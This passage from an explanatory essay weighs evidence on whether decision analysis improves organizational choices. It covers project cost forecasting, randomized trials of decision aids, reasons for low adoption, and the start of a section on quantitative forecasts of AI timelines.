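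A realistic budget can be valuable even if it doesn't reduce a project's cost. When one NASA mission overruns, the agency often has to take money from others and ends up flying fewer missions. A government that knows a railway's likely cost can also compare the railway fairly with a cheaper bus line.

Contingency, however, ties up money that other projects could use. For example, if ten unrelated projects each cost an average of 100 million, with a standard deviation of 20 million, a P70 budget for each includes about 10.5 million of contingency, or 105 million altogether. The combined budgets then have about a 95% chance of covering the group's total cost. A shared reserve of 33 million would give the group a 70% chance. This is a good reason for NASA to hold part of its contingency centrally, but the saving is much smaller if the same problem, such as rising prices, affects every project.

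Managers may also spend contingency because it is available. A project that would cost 130 million on a budget of 100 million would overrun by 30%. If the budget were 140 million, its managers might add features and spend 135 million. The project would then finish 4% under budget, although it cost 5 million more. Norway's lower target for the agency is a sensible precaution against this. Spending part of the contingency is not necessarily wasteful, though, since some of the risks it covers will occur.

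Simulation could save money if it helped managers choose which risks to deal with. NASA's managers can run the model with and without a risk. If, for example, a part has a 30% chance of failing a test, and a failure would cost 20 million, the expected loss is 6 million. Spending 2 million on a backup that removes the risk would save 4 million on average. Project managers told the Inspector General that the process improved communication between cost estimators, schedulers and risk managers, and Prince reports anecdotal evidence of better management. But the managers of MAVEN, a Mars mission that finished 17% under budget, credited early work on risks, mature technology and stable leadership rather than the joint analysis.

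### Has a better forecast stopped a bad project?

The largest saving could come from stopping projects when a more realistic estimate shows that their costs exceed their benefits. The evaluations of the NASA, Norwegian and British schemes described here omit this saving because they measure only the cost of projects that went ahead.

Cantarelli and colleagues summarize the nearest evidence, a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. The study found that reference class forecasting would avoid some losses by rejecting dams that were not worth building, but would also reject some good dams. Overall, it did not improve the projects' economic performance. These rejections must be hypothetical, since all 57 projects were built between 1975 and 2015.

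Adding the same uplift to every cost estimate can easily lead a government to reject a project worth building. Suppose a dam has an estimated cost of 100 million and benefits worth 180 million. Adding the average dam overrun of 96% raises the cost to 196 million, so the government rejects it. This avoids a loss of 70 million if the dam would have cost 250 million, but gives up a gain of 60 million if it would have cost 120 million. Whether the uplift helps depends on how many dams of each kind there are and how well planners can tell them apart.

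Since 2005, outside consultants in Norway have reviewed the choice of concept for a project before the cabinet decides whether to begin detailed planning, so the review could stop projects early. But in the first decade or so, the government rejected few projects, even when they looked unprofitable. When its own agency and the consultants disagreed, it sided with the agency more often. Morten Welde, who studies the scheme, warns in Norwegian SciTech News' *State's large investments smarter than many people think* (2020) that long investigations can commit a government to a project, even if they show that it will cost more or be less useful than expected.

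The consultants had written about 70 of these early reviews by 2015. Researchers could compare the consultants' advice with the cabinet's decisions, count the projects the cabinet dropped or changed after an unfavourable review, and check the results of the projects it approved against that advice. If those projects did no worse than the ones the consultants supported, following the advice more often would probably not have saved much money.

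## What have controlled studies of decision aids found, and which designs work?

None of the schemes for large projects assigned the extra analysis at random, so other differences between the projects may explain their results. Controlled trials avoid this problem by giving a decision aid to some people and not to others who are otherwise similar. These trials have found that structured methods can change what people choose, but they provide much less evidence that the choices turn out better. Apparently no trial has tested full decision analysis on an organization's own large decisions.

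### Teaching entrepreneurs to test their ideas

The trials closest to business decisions involve small firms in Italy and Britain. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. According to a working-paper version, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, all the founders took ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to predict how an idea would perform and test the prediction, as a scientist would. These founders did better than the others and switched to a different idea more often.

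Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, repeated the trial three times and pooled the results with those of the first, covering 759 firms in total. In each trial they randomly assigned firms to one of two versions of a course. Both covered the same tools, such as a one-page diagram of how a business makes money, customer interviews, surveys and experiments. The control group could use the tools however it liked. The other group had to set out a theory of why the business would work, derive hypotheses from it and test them.

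A London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products, and the "solutions" sold much better. His test resembled a value-of-information analysis because he looked for evidence that could change his plans, but the course did not require founders to calculate which option had the highest expected value.

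The researchers interviewed the founders by phone about once a month, for nine months in London and up to 16 months in Italy. The table shows the difference between the trained and control groups in each trial. A "change of direction" means a major change to what the firm offered or to whom.

| Trial | Firms | Share that dropped their idea | Changes of direction per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
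| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The training's most reliable effect was to make firms more likely to drop their ideas. Roughly 39% of the trained firms did so, compared with 29% of the others, and the trained firms' rate was higher in all four trials. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit, because founders who drop a bad idea early can put their time and money into something else. However, nobody knows what the dropped ideas would have earned, and training that made founders too doubtful would also have led more of them to give up.

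Higher average revenue would be good evidence against that worry, since the average includes the firms that gave up, but the revenue result is fragile. Most firms earned little or nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million. If that firm was in the trained group, it alone added about €3,900 to the group's average, more than half of the measured gain. Camuffo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03, using a method that allows for similar results among firms with the same instructor but can understate the uncertainty when there are few instructors. A simple comparison using their published standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.25.

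The first trial's finding that trained founders change direction more often did not recur. In the pooled data, training raised the share of firms that changed direction exactly once by 8 percentage points and lowered the share that changed more than twice by about 4 points. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that trained founders search more efficiently, so they need fewer attempts. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it to fit the results, so it needs testing on new firms.

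The design of these trials is better than their revenue data. Both groups attended the same number of sessions, and each instructor taught both versions, so neither extra attention nor a better teacher can explain the differences. The researchers also kept the groups apart and put founders who knew each other in the same group. The training had only a modest effect on behaviour. It raised founders' scores for how scientifically they made decisions by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 5, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

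### Patient decision aids

Medicine has far more trials. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that explains a choice about treatment or screening, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. These are early steps of decision analysis, although the patient does not have to calculate which option looks best. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review for the health research organization Cochrane, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants.

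The aids clearly help people understand their options. Patients who used them scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Consultations took about a minute and a half longer when patients used an aid during the visit, and there was no clear difference when they used it beforehand.

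Patients with an aid were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40% of patients would make such a choice under usual care, for example, 70% would with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* reports only moderate confidence in this result because few of the trials measured it (21 of the 209 contributed to the estimate). If researchers are more likely to report this outcome when it looks favourable, the true effect is smaller.

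Trials so far have not shown that the aids make people healthier. An earlier edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* found no apparent difference in patients' general health or in their particular condition, based on 11 trials for each. The evidence on costs and on whether patients kept to their decisions was inconclusive, and the 2024 reviewers still call for more research on both.

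This doesn't necessarily mean the aids fail. Suppose an operation and a course of drugs work equally well on average, but some patients dread surgery and others dislike taking pills every day. An aid could help many patients switch to the treatment they prefer, which would leave them better off even if average health didn't change. This argument applies less easily to companies. A company can have several aims, but if it pays for analysis to earn more, analysis that only makes its managers more knowledgeable hasn't achieved that aim.

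The comparison with usual care also limits what the trials show. Usual care could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing at all, so patients with an aid often received more relevant facts, which may explain why they knew more. The trials don't show that a structured aid works better than an equally long leaflet without that structure. A few trials in the earlier edition came closer to testing this by comparing detailed aids with simple ones. In three trials about hormone therapy for the menopause, women with the detailed aid were 27% less likely to choose the therapy than those with a simple one. This suggests that an aid's content can change decisions, but it doesn't show which group chose better.

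### A detective game and a racing team

Training might improve decisions without anyone analysing each one. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Graduate business students in Paris played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game gave them feedback on their own biased judgments and taught them to look for evidence that could prove them wrong.

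In an ordinary class, without any mention of the game, the same students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the prize money favour racing, but comparing two graphs shows that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. Some students had played the game before they saw the case, and others were due to play it afterwards.

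Of the 182 students who had already played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13 percentage points, a relative reduction of 19%. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the reduction as 29%, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. The effect had not clearly faded among students who had played more than six weeks earlier.

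The students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up early. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who played within three days before or after the case. These students should be more alike than the whole sample, yet the gap was wider, at 48% against 73%. The effect also remained after adjusting for grades and scores on a test of reflective thinking.

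Neither check rules out that the game simply made students more cautious. Withdrawing was the right answer in this case, so general caution would have looked like better judgment. The trained students were less confident in their choices, although Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not explain the effect. The trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it. A second case in which the team should race would help settle this. If trained students withdrew more often in that case too, the game would have made them more cautious without improving their decisions.

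The word "field" in the title is also a strong term for a classroom exercise. The students had no real engine at risk and no colleagues with careers invested in the race.

### When people like an aid that makes them worse

Companies often give forecasters best-case and worst-case scenarios so that they consider a wider range of outcomes. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, tested this practice on 68 business students taking a forecasting course. The students saw 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products. One group saw only the sales figures, while the others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

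Goodwin and colleagues generated the sales figures as random variation around a constant average of 125 units, so they knew the best forecast, which real companies never do. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 17 units, while those with scenarios missed it by about 24, whether the scenarios were mild or extreme. Forecasting software missed it by 11.

The production plans made with scenarios were also worse. Making 125 units of each product would have given the highest possible expected sales, 696 units. The plans made without scenarios gave 665, and those made with scenarios gave 628 or 643. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and adjusted the plans to use the full capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly. Poorer forecasts therefore seem to explain most of the harm.

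The students seem to have believed the optimistic story when the latest sales figure was high and the pessimistic one when it was low, rather than weighing the two against each other. When sales were relatively steady, a latest figure 10 units above average raised the forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. The scenarios did not cure overconfidence either, since nearly every student in every group underestimated how much demand could vary. Yet the students who had read the scenarios rated their usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

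The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of scenarios, because the stories contained no information about the next week's demand. A real report of trouble at a supplier might well be worth acting on. But the students' ratings show the risk of evaluating a decision aid by asking its users. Aldag and Power raised a similar concern in the 1980s, that users of computer-assisted decision analysis may be satisfied with a program that does not improve their decisions.

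The same concern applies to decision conferences, in which a facilitator builds a model with the people who have to decide, much as Phillips did with the British manufacturer. Participants' ratings are the easiest result to collect, but as with Wilmot's session, they can show only whether people found the meeting useful, not whether they chose better.

Schilling and colleagues have studied a more specific result, group alignment, which is how far members come to share a view of the decision. Alignment matters because a strategy can fail if half the board quietly works against it. Researchers can measure it by asking members to rank the options privately before and after the meeting. But a group can unite behind a bad option, and members might come to agree after two days together even without a model.

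### Equal time for the comparison group

A team that uses decision analysis usually spends more time on the decision than one that doesn't. It also gets a facilitator, better information and a reason to hear from quieter colleagues. Any improvement in its decisions may come entirely from these differences rather than from the probabilities and calculations.

A study with three groups could separate the effect of the extra discussion from that of the quantitative analysis. The first group decides as it normally would. The second gets the same hours, facilitator and documents as the third, but discusses the options and risks only in words. The third also uses probabilities, values and the calculation. Suppose that 30% of the first group's decisions succeed, 38% of the second's and 40% of the third's. If the study had compared only the first and third groups, the analysis would seem to have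 added 10 points, although 8 of them came from the extra discussion. The company could then get most of the gain by holding the meetings without building the model. If the second group had succeeded only 31% of the time, 9 of the 10 points would have come from the quantitative analysis.

Among the studies described here, the entrepreneur trials come closest to this standard, because both groups had the same amount of training. Most of the patient trials do not meet it. In Paris, the untrained students spent as long on the racing case as the trained ones but had no training of any kind beforehand. Giving them a game on an unrelated subject first would have made the comparison fairer.

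Someone in the discussion group may start calculating on a spreadsheet, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the model's effect. Facilitators who believe in the model may also put less effort into the sessions without it. Both problems would be smaller if the same facilitators ran both groups and an observer noted what each group did.

Giving every group equal time can also hide the delay that analysis causes, for example when the analysis takes three months and the normal process takes one. A study therefore still needs a group that decides as usual to work out whether the analysis is worth doing.

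### Designs for rare, large decisions

No single study design can answer every question about a board's decisions, because the main designs can show different things and are prone to different errors.

| Design | What it identifies | What it costs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of cases or teams | The average effect of offering the analysis | Some important decisions go without it | Too few cases; teams copy the method from one another |
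| Staggered introduction in random order | The effect while some divisions are still waiting | Little, if the company planned to introduce the method anyway | Divisions start early; decisions straddle the starting date |
| Parallel panels, with and without the aid | Whether the aid changes the choice in the same case | Twice as much of senior people's time | Panels talk to each other; a panel with no real power takes less care |
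| Natural experiment | The effect where an outside event or rule determines who uses the analysis | Mainly researchers' time | Other changes at the same moment; people evade the rule |
| Choices recorded before the analysis | Whether people change their minds after seeing it | A few minutes per person | They would have changed anyway, or stick to what they wrote |

**Random assignment.** A company can assign either individual decisions or whole teams. Assigning decisions gives more cases, but a team that has used the analysis once may think differently about the next decision, even without it. Assigning teams avoids this at the price of a smaller effective sample, because decisions by the same team tend to resemble each other. Suppose 20 teams make 10 decisions each, and the results of any two decisions by the same team have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 decisions then provide only as much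 information as

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71 independent decisions.

Managers may also ignore an analysis that the company assigns to them. If only half of them use it, the measured effect falls by half, and the trial needs four times as many decisions to detect it. The company should still compare all the managers who were assigned an analysis with all those who were not, because the managers who chose to use it might have made better decisions anyway.

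In a **staggered introduction**, a company with 12 divisions could introduce decision analysis in three of them every six months, in random order. Managers may accept this more readily than a permanent control group because every division eventually gets the method. The company must compare divisions at the same date. Otherwise a rise in the oil price halfway through would look like a benefit of the analysis. The comparison ends when the last three divisions start, after a year and a half, so this design is better for measuring forecasts and choices than profits that take ten years to arrive.

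An organization can best estimate what it would have decided without a decision aid by giving two panels the same papers and only one panel the aid. Because two panels will sometimes disagree anyway, it also needs pairs in which neither panel has the aid. If those pairs disagree on 30% of cases, and pairs with one aided panel disagree on 35%, the aid probably changes few choices.

When an aided and an unaided panel disagree, the company could follow one of them at random and see how the project turns out. This requires far fewer projects than a comparison of all projects. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 projects in each group, or 2,740 altogether. Suppose the panels agree on 80% of cases. The whole improvement must then come from the other 20%, where the success rate would have to rise by 25 points, say from 30% to 55%. Detecting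 that takes about 58 projects in each group, or 116 disagreements, which would arise from about 580 decisions.

That is still too many for most boards, though several drug companies could manage that many together. It also works only if both choices produce a result the company can observe, as when the panels choose between two designs for the same plant. If one panel wants to build and the other doesn't, a company that follows the second panel never learns how the plant would have done.

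Natural experiments are sometimes possible when outside events force analysis on an organization, as the court rulings did to the SEC, or when a rule sets a fixed threshold for review. In Norway, researchers could compare projects estimated at just above the 1 billion kroner threshold for outside review with projects estimated at just below it, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. However, agencies could trim their estimates to avoid review, and an unusual number of projects just below the threshold would suggest that they had. The result would also apply only to projects of about that size.

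**Recording choices in advance** is the least expensive design and the easiest to start with. Before anyone sees the analysis, each board member privately writes down which option they would choose, how sure they are, and what finding would change their mind. The answers provide the baseline needed for estimates like Kodak's and show whether any plausible finding could have changed the decision.

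The record alone can't show that the numbers changed anyone's mind, because people also change their minds after talking to colleagues. To test this, a company could randomly assign each decision to either the full analysis or an equally long discussion, then ask for a second private choice. If discussion alone changes 10% of choices and analysis changes 40%, about 29 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A company that makes 20 large decisions a year would need about three years.

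It takes longer to learn whether the new choices are better. Forecasts of construction cost, opening date or first-year sales can provide some evidence years before the final profit is known. Outside experts could also compare the board's original choice with its later one, without being told which was which, but they might share the board's mistakes. A quicker check is to give the same teams a few invented cases with known answers, as Goodwin and colleagues did. The bold choice should be right in some cases and the cautious one in others, so that a method can't score well just by making everyone more careful.

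## Why do organizations use decision analysis less than its advocates expected?

Nobody seems to have tested full decision analysis on organizations' own large decisions, so some critics judge it by how few organizations use it. Macmillan cites Tocher, who argued in the 1970s that managers ignore the method because it adds nothing to their decisions. Low use would be strong evidence against decision analysis if managers understood it, could see its benefits and stood to gain from using it, but all three conditions are doubtful.

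### How large is the gap?

Oil companies use decision analysis more than almost any other industry. Yet most of the British operators Macmillan interviewed had started within the previous five years, although Grayson had applied the method to drilling by 1960. Her scores for 20 companies show that they used some parts of it far more than others:

| Technique | Routine use | Partial use | No use |
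|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating how much oil a prospect holds | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Calculating an EMV with a decision tree | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Using low, middle and high reserves in the economic model | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Simulating a prospect's economics | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Option theory | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Preference theory | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Option theory is another name for real options analysis, and preference theory for Howard's utility curves. Their scores are probably too high, because Macmillan found nobody using either method in the interviews. The companies with partial scores seem to have got them for knowing the methods existed.

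Drug companies also use some parts of decision analysis more than others. *Session 1* (2025), a survey by EFSPI, the European federation of drug-industry statisticians, asked leading statisticians how they contribute to decisions. Their most common contributions were estimates of a drug's probability of success, one-off tables and charts, and rules for when to proceed. The survey listed scenario analysis and decision frameworks only as possible emerging areas.

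Finance departments mostly use simpler methods. AFP, an association of corporate finance staff, reports that 83% of the organizations it surveyed use discounted cash flow (AFP 2026). Half adjust their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from an investment, in response to market volatility, geopolitics or regulation. Raising the hurdle rate allows for uncertainty without stating any probabilities.

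### Poor understanding and habit

Newman, Begg and Welsh (2018), in *Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made*, interviewed 34 senior people at six oil and gas companies, nearly all of them in Australia. They then surveyed 78 people, including some of the interviewees. In the survey, 94% agreed that companies should use decision analysis for major project decisions, but only 50% agreed that they do. Newman and colleagues examined six possible reasons:

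| Possible reason | Main evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| People don't understand the method well | The researchers rated only 25% of interviewees as having a good understanding | Yes |
| People rely mainly on experience and judgment | 55% agreed | Yes |
| Schedules drive projects | 97% agreed that they often do | Yes |
| The method seems complicated | 32% agreed | No |
| Teams don't know what the decision maker wants | 92% said that teams spend time finding out | No |
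| Teams don't check decision quality early enough to plan their work | 57% said that they do | No |

The evidence of poor understanding is the most convincing. Of the 34 interviewees, 19 said they knew the six elements of decision quality, but these 19 could name only 2.4 on average. Nobody named all six, and three people named none. Yet 84% of the survey respondents said they regularly checked decision quality before making a decision.

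One of Macmillan's interviewees described showing his board nine linked projects with a combined EMV of £50 million. The directors thought this meant the company was worth only £50 million and were disappointed, although a positive EMV meant the projects were worth doing.

Macmillan's interviewees partly blamed chief executives' age. These executives had started work when engineers used slide rules, and companies often trained only their technical staff in the new methods. Two decades later, Newman and colleagues rated their interviewees' understanding as only about "fair" on average. If age were the main problem, understanding should have improved as younger staff were promoted, although Newman and colleagues studied mostly different companies in another country.

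The survey's evidence on experience and schedules is weaker. Newman and colleagues counted a reason as supported if significantly more people agreed with it than random answering would produce. That shows that agreement is common, but not that the reason explains why companies avoid decision analysis. Almost everyone reports schedule pressure, so it can't explain why half the respondents report using the method and others don't. A more informative test would check whether the people who rely most on judgment also report the least analysis.

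Relying on experience can also be sensible. Newman and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agree that intuition works best for people who have faced many similar situations and quickly learned how their choices turned out. One fire commander told Klein that he never made decisions, because he could usually see what to do. Large oil projects differ from one another and take years to produce results, so a manager's confidence about them is less reliable.

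Companies may also keep old methods to avoid the work of changing them. Some of Macmillan's interviewees knew their approach was out of date, but their companies had already written manuals and trained staff and didn't want to start again. Graham compared surveys conducted two decades apart and similarly described companies' financial decision rules as "sticky".

The survey has other limits. About two-thirds of the people it reached worked for two companies, and the researchers started with people they knew. The questions did not define decision analysis, so some respondents may have counted any kind of analysis. Two of the three researchers also belong to the Society of Decision Professionals, and all three assumed from the start that companies use the method too little.

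### Lack of proof

Managers may avoid decision analysis because nobody has shown that it is worthwhile. Clemen thought this was one reason for its low use, and he understood why analysts might prefer not to test their own method. Several of Macmillan's interviewees said their managers saw no value in decision analysis, and that the lack of studies made this perception worse.

Some of the managers' doubts were about the techniques themselves. Users disagreed about whether the shape of the probability distributions in a simulation affected the result. Three said it made little difference. Another company had used different distributions to calculate one prospect's reserves from the same data, got "quite a range of numbers", and told its staff to use the same type every time.

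But companies don't usually wait for proof before adopting a method. About 90% of large companies now use discount rates, although most studies found no link between sophisticated investment appraisal and performance. If a lack of proof were the main obstacle, favourable evidence should have protected decision analysis. Yet Kodak's group of analysts had shrunk to one person by the time Clemen and Kwit published their billion-dollar estimate. A lack of proof probably matters most when managers already have another reason to resist the method.

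### Blame and discretion

An explicit probability can be awkward for the person who has to act on it. Suppose a discovery would help a manager's career as much as a dry hole would hurt it. With a 25% chance of oil, the manager expects to lose from drilling, even though the well has an EMV of 7.5 million for the company. A manager who wants to drill anyway may prefer not to have the 75% chance of failure written down.

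The same figure could protect the manager by showing that the company knew the risk and accepted it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether senior people judge decisions by their results, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest they often will.

Analysis also limits a manager's discretion. One of Macmillan's interviewees said a decision tree lets everyone see the answer, which leaves senior managers wondering what their role is. A manager at another company joked that blind faith was a better technique "because then you are the boss". However, many of these accounts come from staff describing their superiors, and people whose work is ignored may be too quick to blame their superiors' insecurity.

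Incentives may also partly explain schedule pressure. Walkup and Ligon, whom Newman and colleagues cite, wrote in 2006 that oil companies reward project teams for getting projects approved and finished, usually the faster the better. A team rewarded this way has little reason to spend three months on an analysis that might stop its project.

### Analysis for show

Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations gather more information than they use and then ask for more, because gathering it shows that they take decisions seriously. A company that does analysis for this reason may own the software and produce a report for every project, but make its choices in some other way.

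Macmillan found that in companies with poorly defined procedures, staff often did the analysis only to satisfy the rules. One interviewee said that when a project's expected monetary value was highly negative but managers liked it, they could either "fiddle the numbers" or call the project strategically good. Another had seen bids suddenly double in meetings because somebody liked the prospect. NASA's project teams also used simulations to justify existing estimates. Many US agencies show no sign of having used their own analyses of proposed rules.

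Unused analysis isn't always for show, though. Feldman and March also pointed out that organizations collect information to watch for surprises, without a particular decision in mind. An analysis that confirms a plan looks the same on file whether or not managers took it seriously, but the dates could help to tell the two cases apart. If a company regularly signs contracts or announces projects before the analyses are finished, those analyses can't have influenced its choices.

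Macmillan quotes a more favourable view from Langley, who argued in 1995 that formal analysis matters most when people who don't quite trust one another share power. They use it to persuade and to check one another's proposals, which can expose errors even if everyone is pursuing their own interests.

### Distrust of models that make mistakes

People may also reject a useful model because they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments on this in 2015. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

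Later experiments qualify this finding. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary people often follow advice more closely if they think it comes from an algorithm, but that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did.

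Decision analysis should provoke less of this distrust than a fixed algorithm, because managers can supply and change the inputs. In Macmillan's sample, managers who took part in the analysis tended to trust it more, although they may have taken part because they already trusted it. Distrust after errors also can't explain why a company never tried the method. Even companies that use it may wait years to see whether a forecast was wrong.

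### When it makes sense not to analyse

Many decisions are too small to justify a formal analysis. If an analysis costs 0.3 million and changing a choice gains 0.5 million on average, analyses must change more than 60% of choices to pay for themselves. Most of the companies in Macmillan's sample required decision analysis only for investments above a certain cost.

Even advocates of decision analysis don't want companies to use it for everything. Ralph Keeney, one of its pioneers, guessed that of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 deserve careful thought but only 50 deserve a complete decision analysis. He estimated that about 10 get a quantitative one. By these figures, the method is used a fifth as often as it should be, but more than 99% of decisions don't need it.

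The choice of technique can also depend on the company. One small oil company told Macmillan that it had only one or two developments under way at a time, so it had no real portfolio to analyse. In *Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry*, Mackie (2007) found that oil companies fit their decision process to the type of decision, and argued that they are right to do so.

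For a large project, delay is a better reason to avoid analysis than the analysts' fees. If a field has an NPV of 1,000 million, starting three months later costs about 24 million at a 10% discount rate, so the analysis would have to raise the field's value by about 2.4% to make up for the delay. That may be realistic while the company is still choosing among designs, but less so once it has chosen one.

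### Which explanations fit the pattern of use?

Fifteen of Macmillan's 20 companies routinely simulated how much oil a prospect held, but none routinely simulated what it would be worth. These companies knew how to run a simulation, so ignorance of the technique can't explain why they didn't simulate value. One interviewee blamed the workload, saying his staff struggled to collect enough data for even a single estimate of costs and that "the system would break down" if they had to do more.

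Incentives could also explain this pattern. Geologists estimate the reserves, but senior managers have to act on the economics, so companies stop using probabilities at the point where they would start to limit managers' discretion. Cheaper software and data should have led more companies to simulate the economics if workload is the main obstacle, but should have made little difference if managers are protecting their discretion. Repeating Macmillan's interviews could help show which explanation is right.

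Schlumberger's *Perceived Value and Popularity of Decision Analysis Tools in Upstream Asset Valuations* (2012), a survey with 308 respondents, found that larger companies used several of the tools more. This fits both the cost explanation, because larger companies can spread the cost of specialists over more projects, and Langley's argument, because their colleagues know one another less well. Acceptance of some tools also varied considerably between job functions, which suggests that training or professional interests matter as well as the value to the company.

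Schlumberger also found that some well-established tools struggled to gain acceptance even though their users valued them. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies try the tools and find them useless, because people who find a tool unhelpful tend to stop using it, so the remaining users will be the satisfied ones.

The Australian survey doesn't fit well with the idea that organizations skip decision analysis for sensible reasons. Its respondents were talking about major projects, and nearly all of them thought companies should use decision analysis for these. However, they could agree with that statement without committing to anything, and the separate interviews suggest that many people in such jobs don't understand the method well. To judge whether skipping the analysis is sensible, companies would need to know how often it changes a choice, and few seem to record this.

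Better surveys could at least distinguish managers who don't know a method from those who know it but choose not to use it. Colin, Abellan and Saint-Hilary describe a survey of drug companies that asked statisticians, other staff and decision makers which methods they knew as well as which they used. If managers know a method and still don't use it, training alone is unlikely to help. A company could go further by randomly offering some teams free analysts and others training, then comparing how much each offer increased the use of decision analysis.

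### Would competition have spread a valuable method?

If decision analysis makes money, companies that use it should grow faster than those that don't, and rivals should copy them or fail. By that reasoning, its limited use more than half a century after Howard named it would suggest that it isn't worth much.

An experiment in India shows that competition can work much more slowly than this. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants owned by large textile firms. The consultants introduced basic practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. In 2013, Bloom and colleagues reported that productivity rose 17% in the first year relative to control plants. The firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would help. Competition hadn't driven out the badly run firms,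 partly because the owners of better ones had too little time to manage more plants.

Organizations can also lose useful practices. When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, and one of the most common reasons was that managers had left. Kodak's analysts dispersed similarly. The loss of a programme is therefore only weak evidence that it wasn't working.

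Oil companies have less excuse than Indian textile firms for missing a large benefit, because they can easily hire consultants and have known about decision analysis for decades. But a textile firm can see its defects fall within months, while an oil company may wait 15 years for the results of an investment and still not know what the alternative would have earned. The oil company therefore can't measure any advantage it gets from decision analysis, and its rivals can't easily copy it.

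How widely organizations use decision analysis is therefore weak evidence of whether it works, as the spread of discounted cash flow shows. Slow adoption is especially weak evidence against it if its benefit is only a per cent or two.

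## Have quantitative models of AI's future changed strategy or funding so far?

Funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have to commit money years before they know how capable AI will become. Some have paid for models that estimate when it will match human experts, but there is little public evidence that these models changed what anyone funded. The best-documented case of forecasts informing funding is a grant programme of about $25 million, which drew partly on a forecasting tournament rather than a model. One funder increased its spending by much more, which it attributes to seeing what new AI systems could do.

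### What the models compute

Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation developers can afford, adjusted for how efficiently their software uses it. If growth is constant,

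years to human-level AI = log(computation needed / effective compute today) / log(yearly growth factor).

Cotra's median was around 2050. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median earlier, to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both use Cotra's method to set the computation needed. They then divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how automating those tasks would bring the date forward.

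A funder could use Cotra's date to decide how fast to spend its money. Davidson's model and GATE could also help it decide what needs to be ready before AI starts doing much of the research, because progress could then become too fast for projects that take years to set up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using to write code. The group originally based the date on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes in half of attempts. In mid-2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. It also changed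 the model so it could estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power.

The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that the doubling time is 5 months and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The answer then depends on how much AI helps programmers now:

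| Present uplift | Source | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 |
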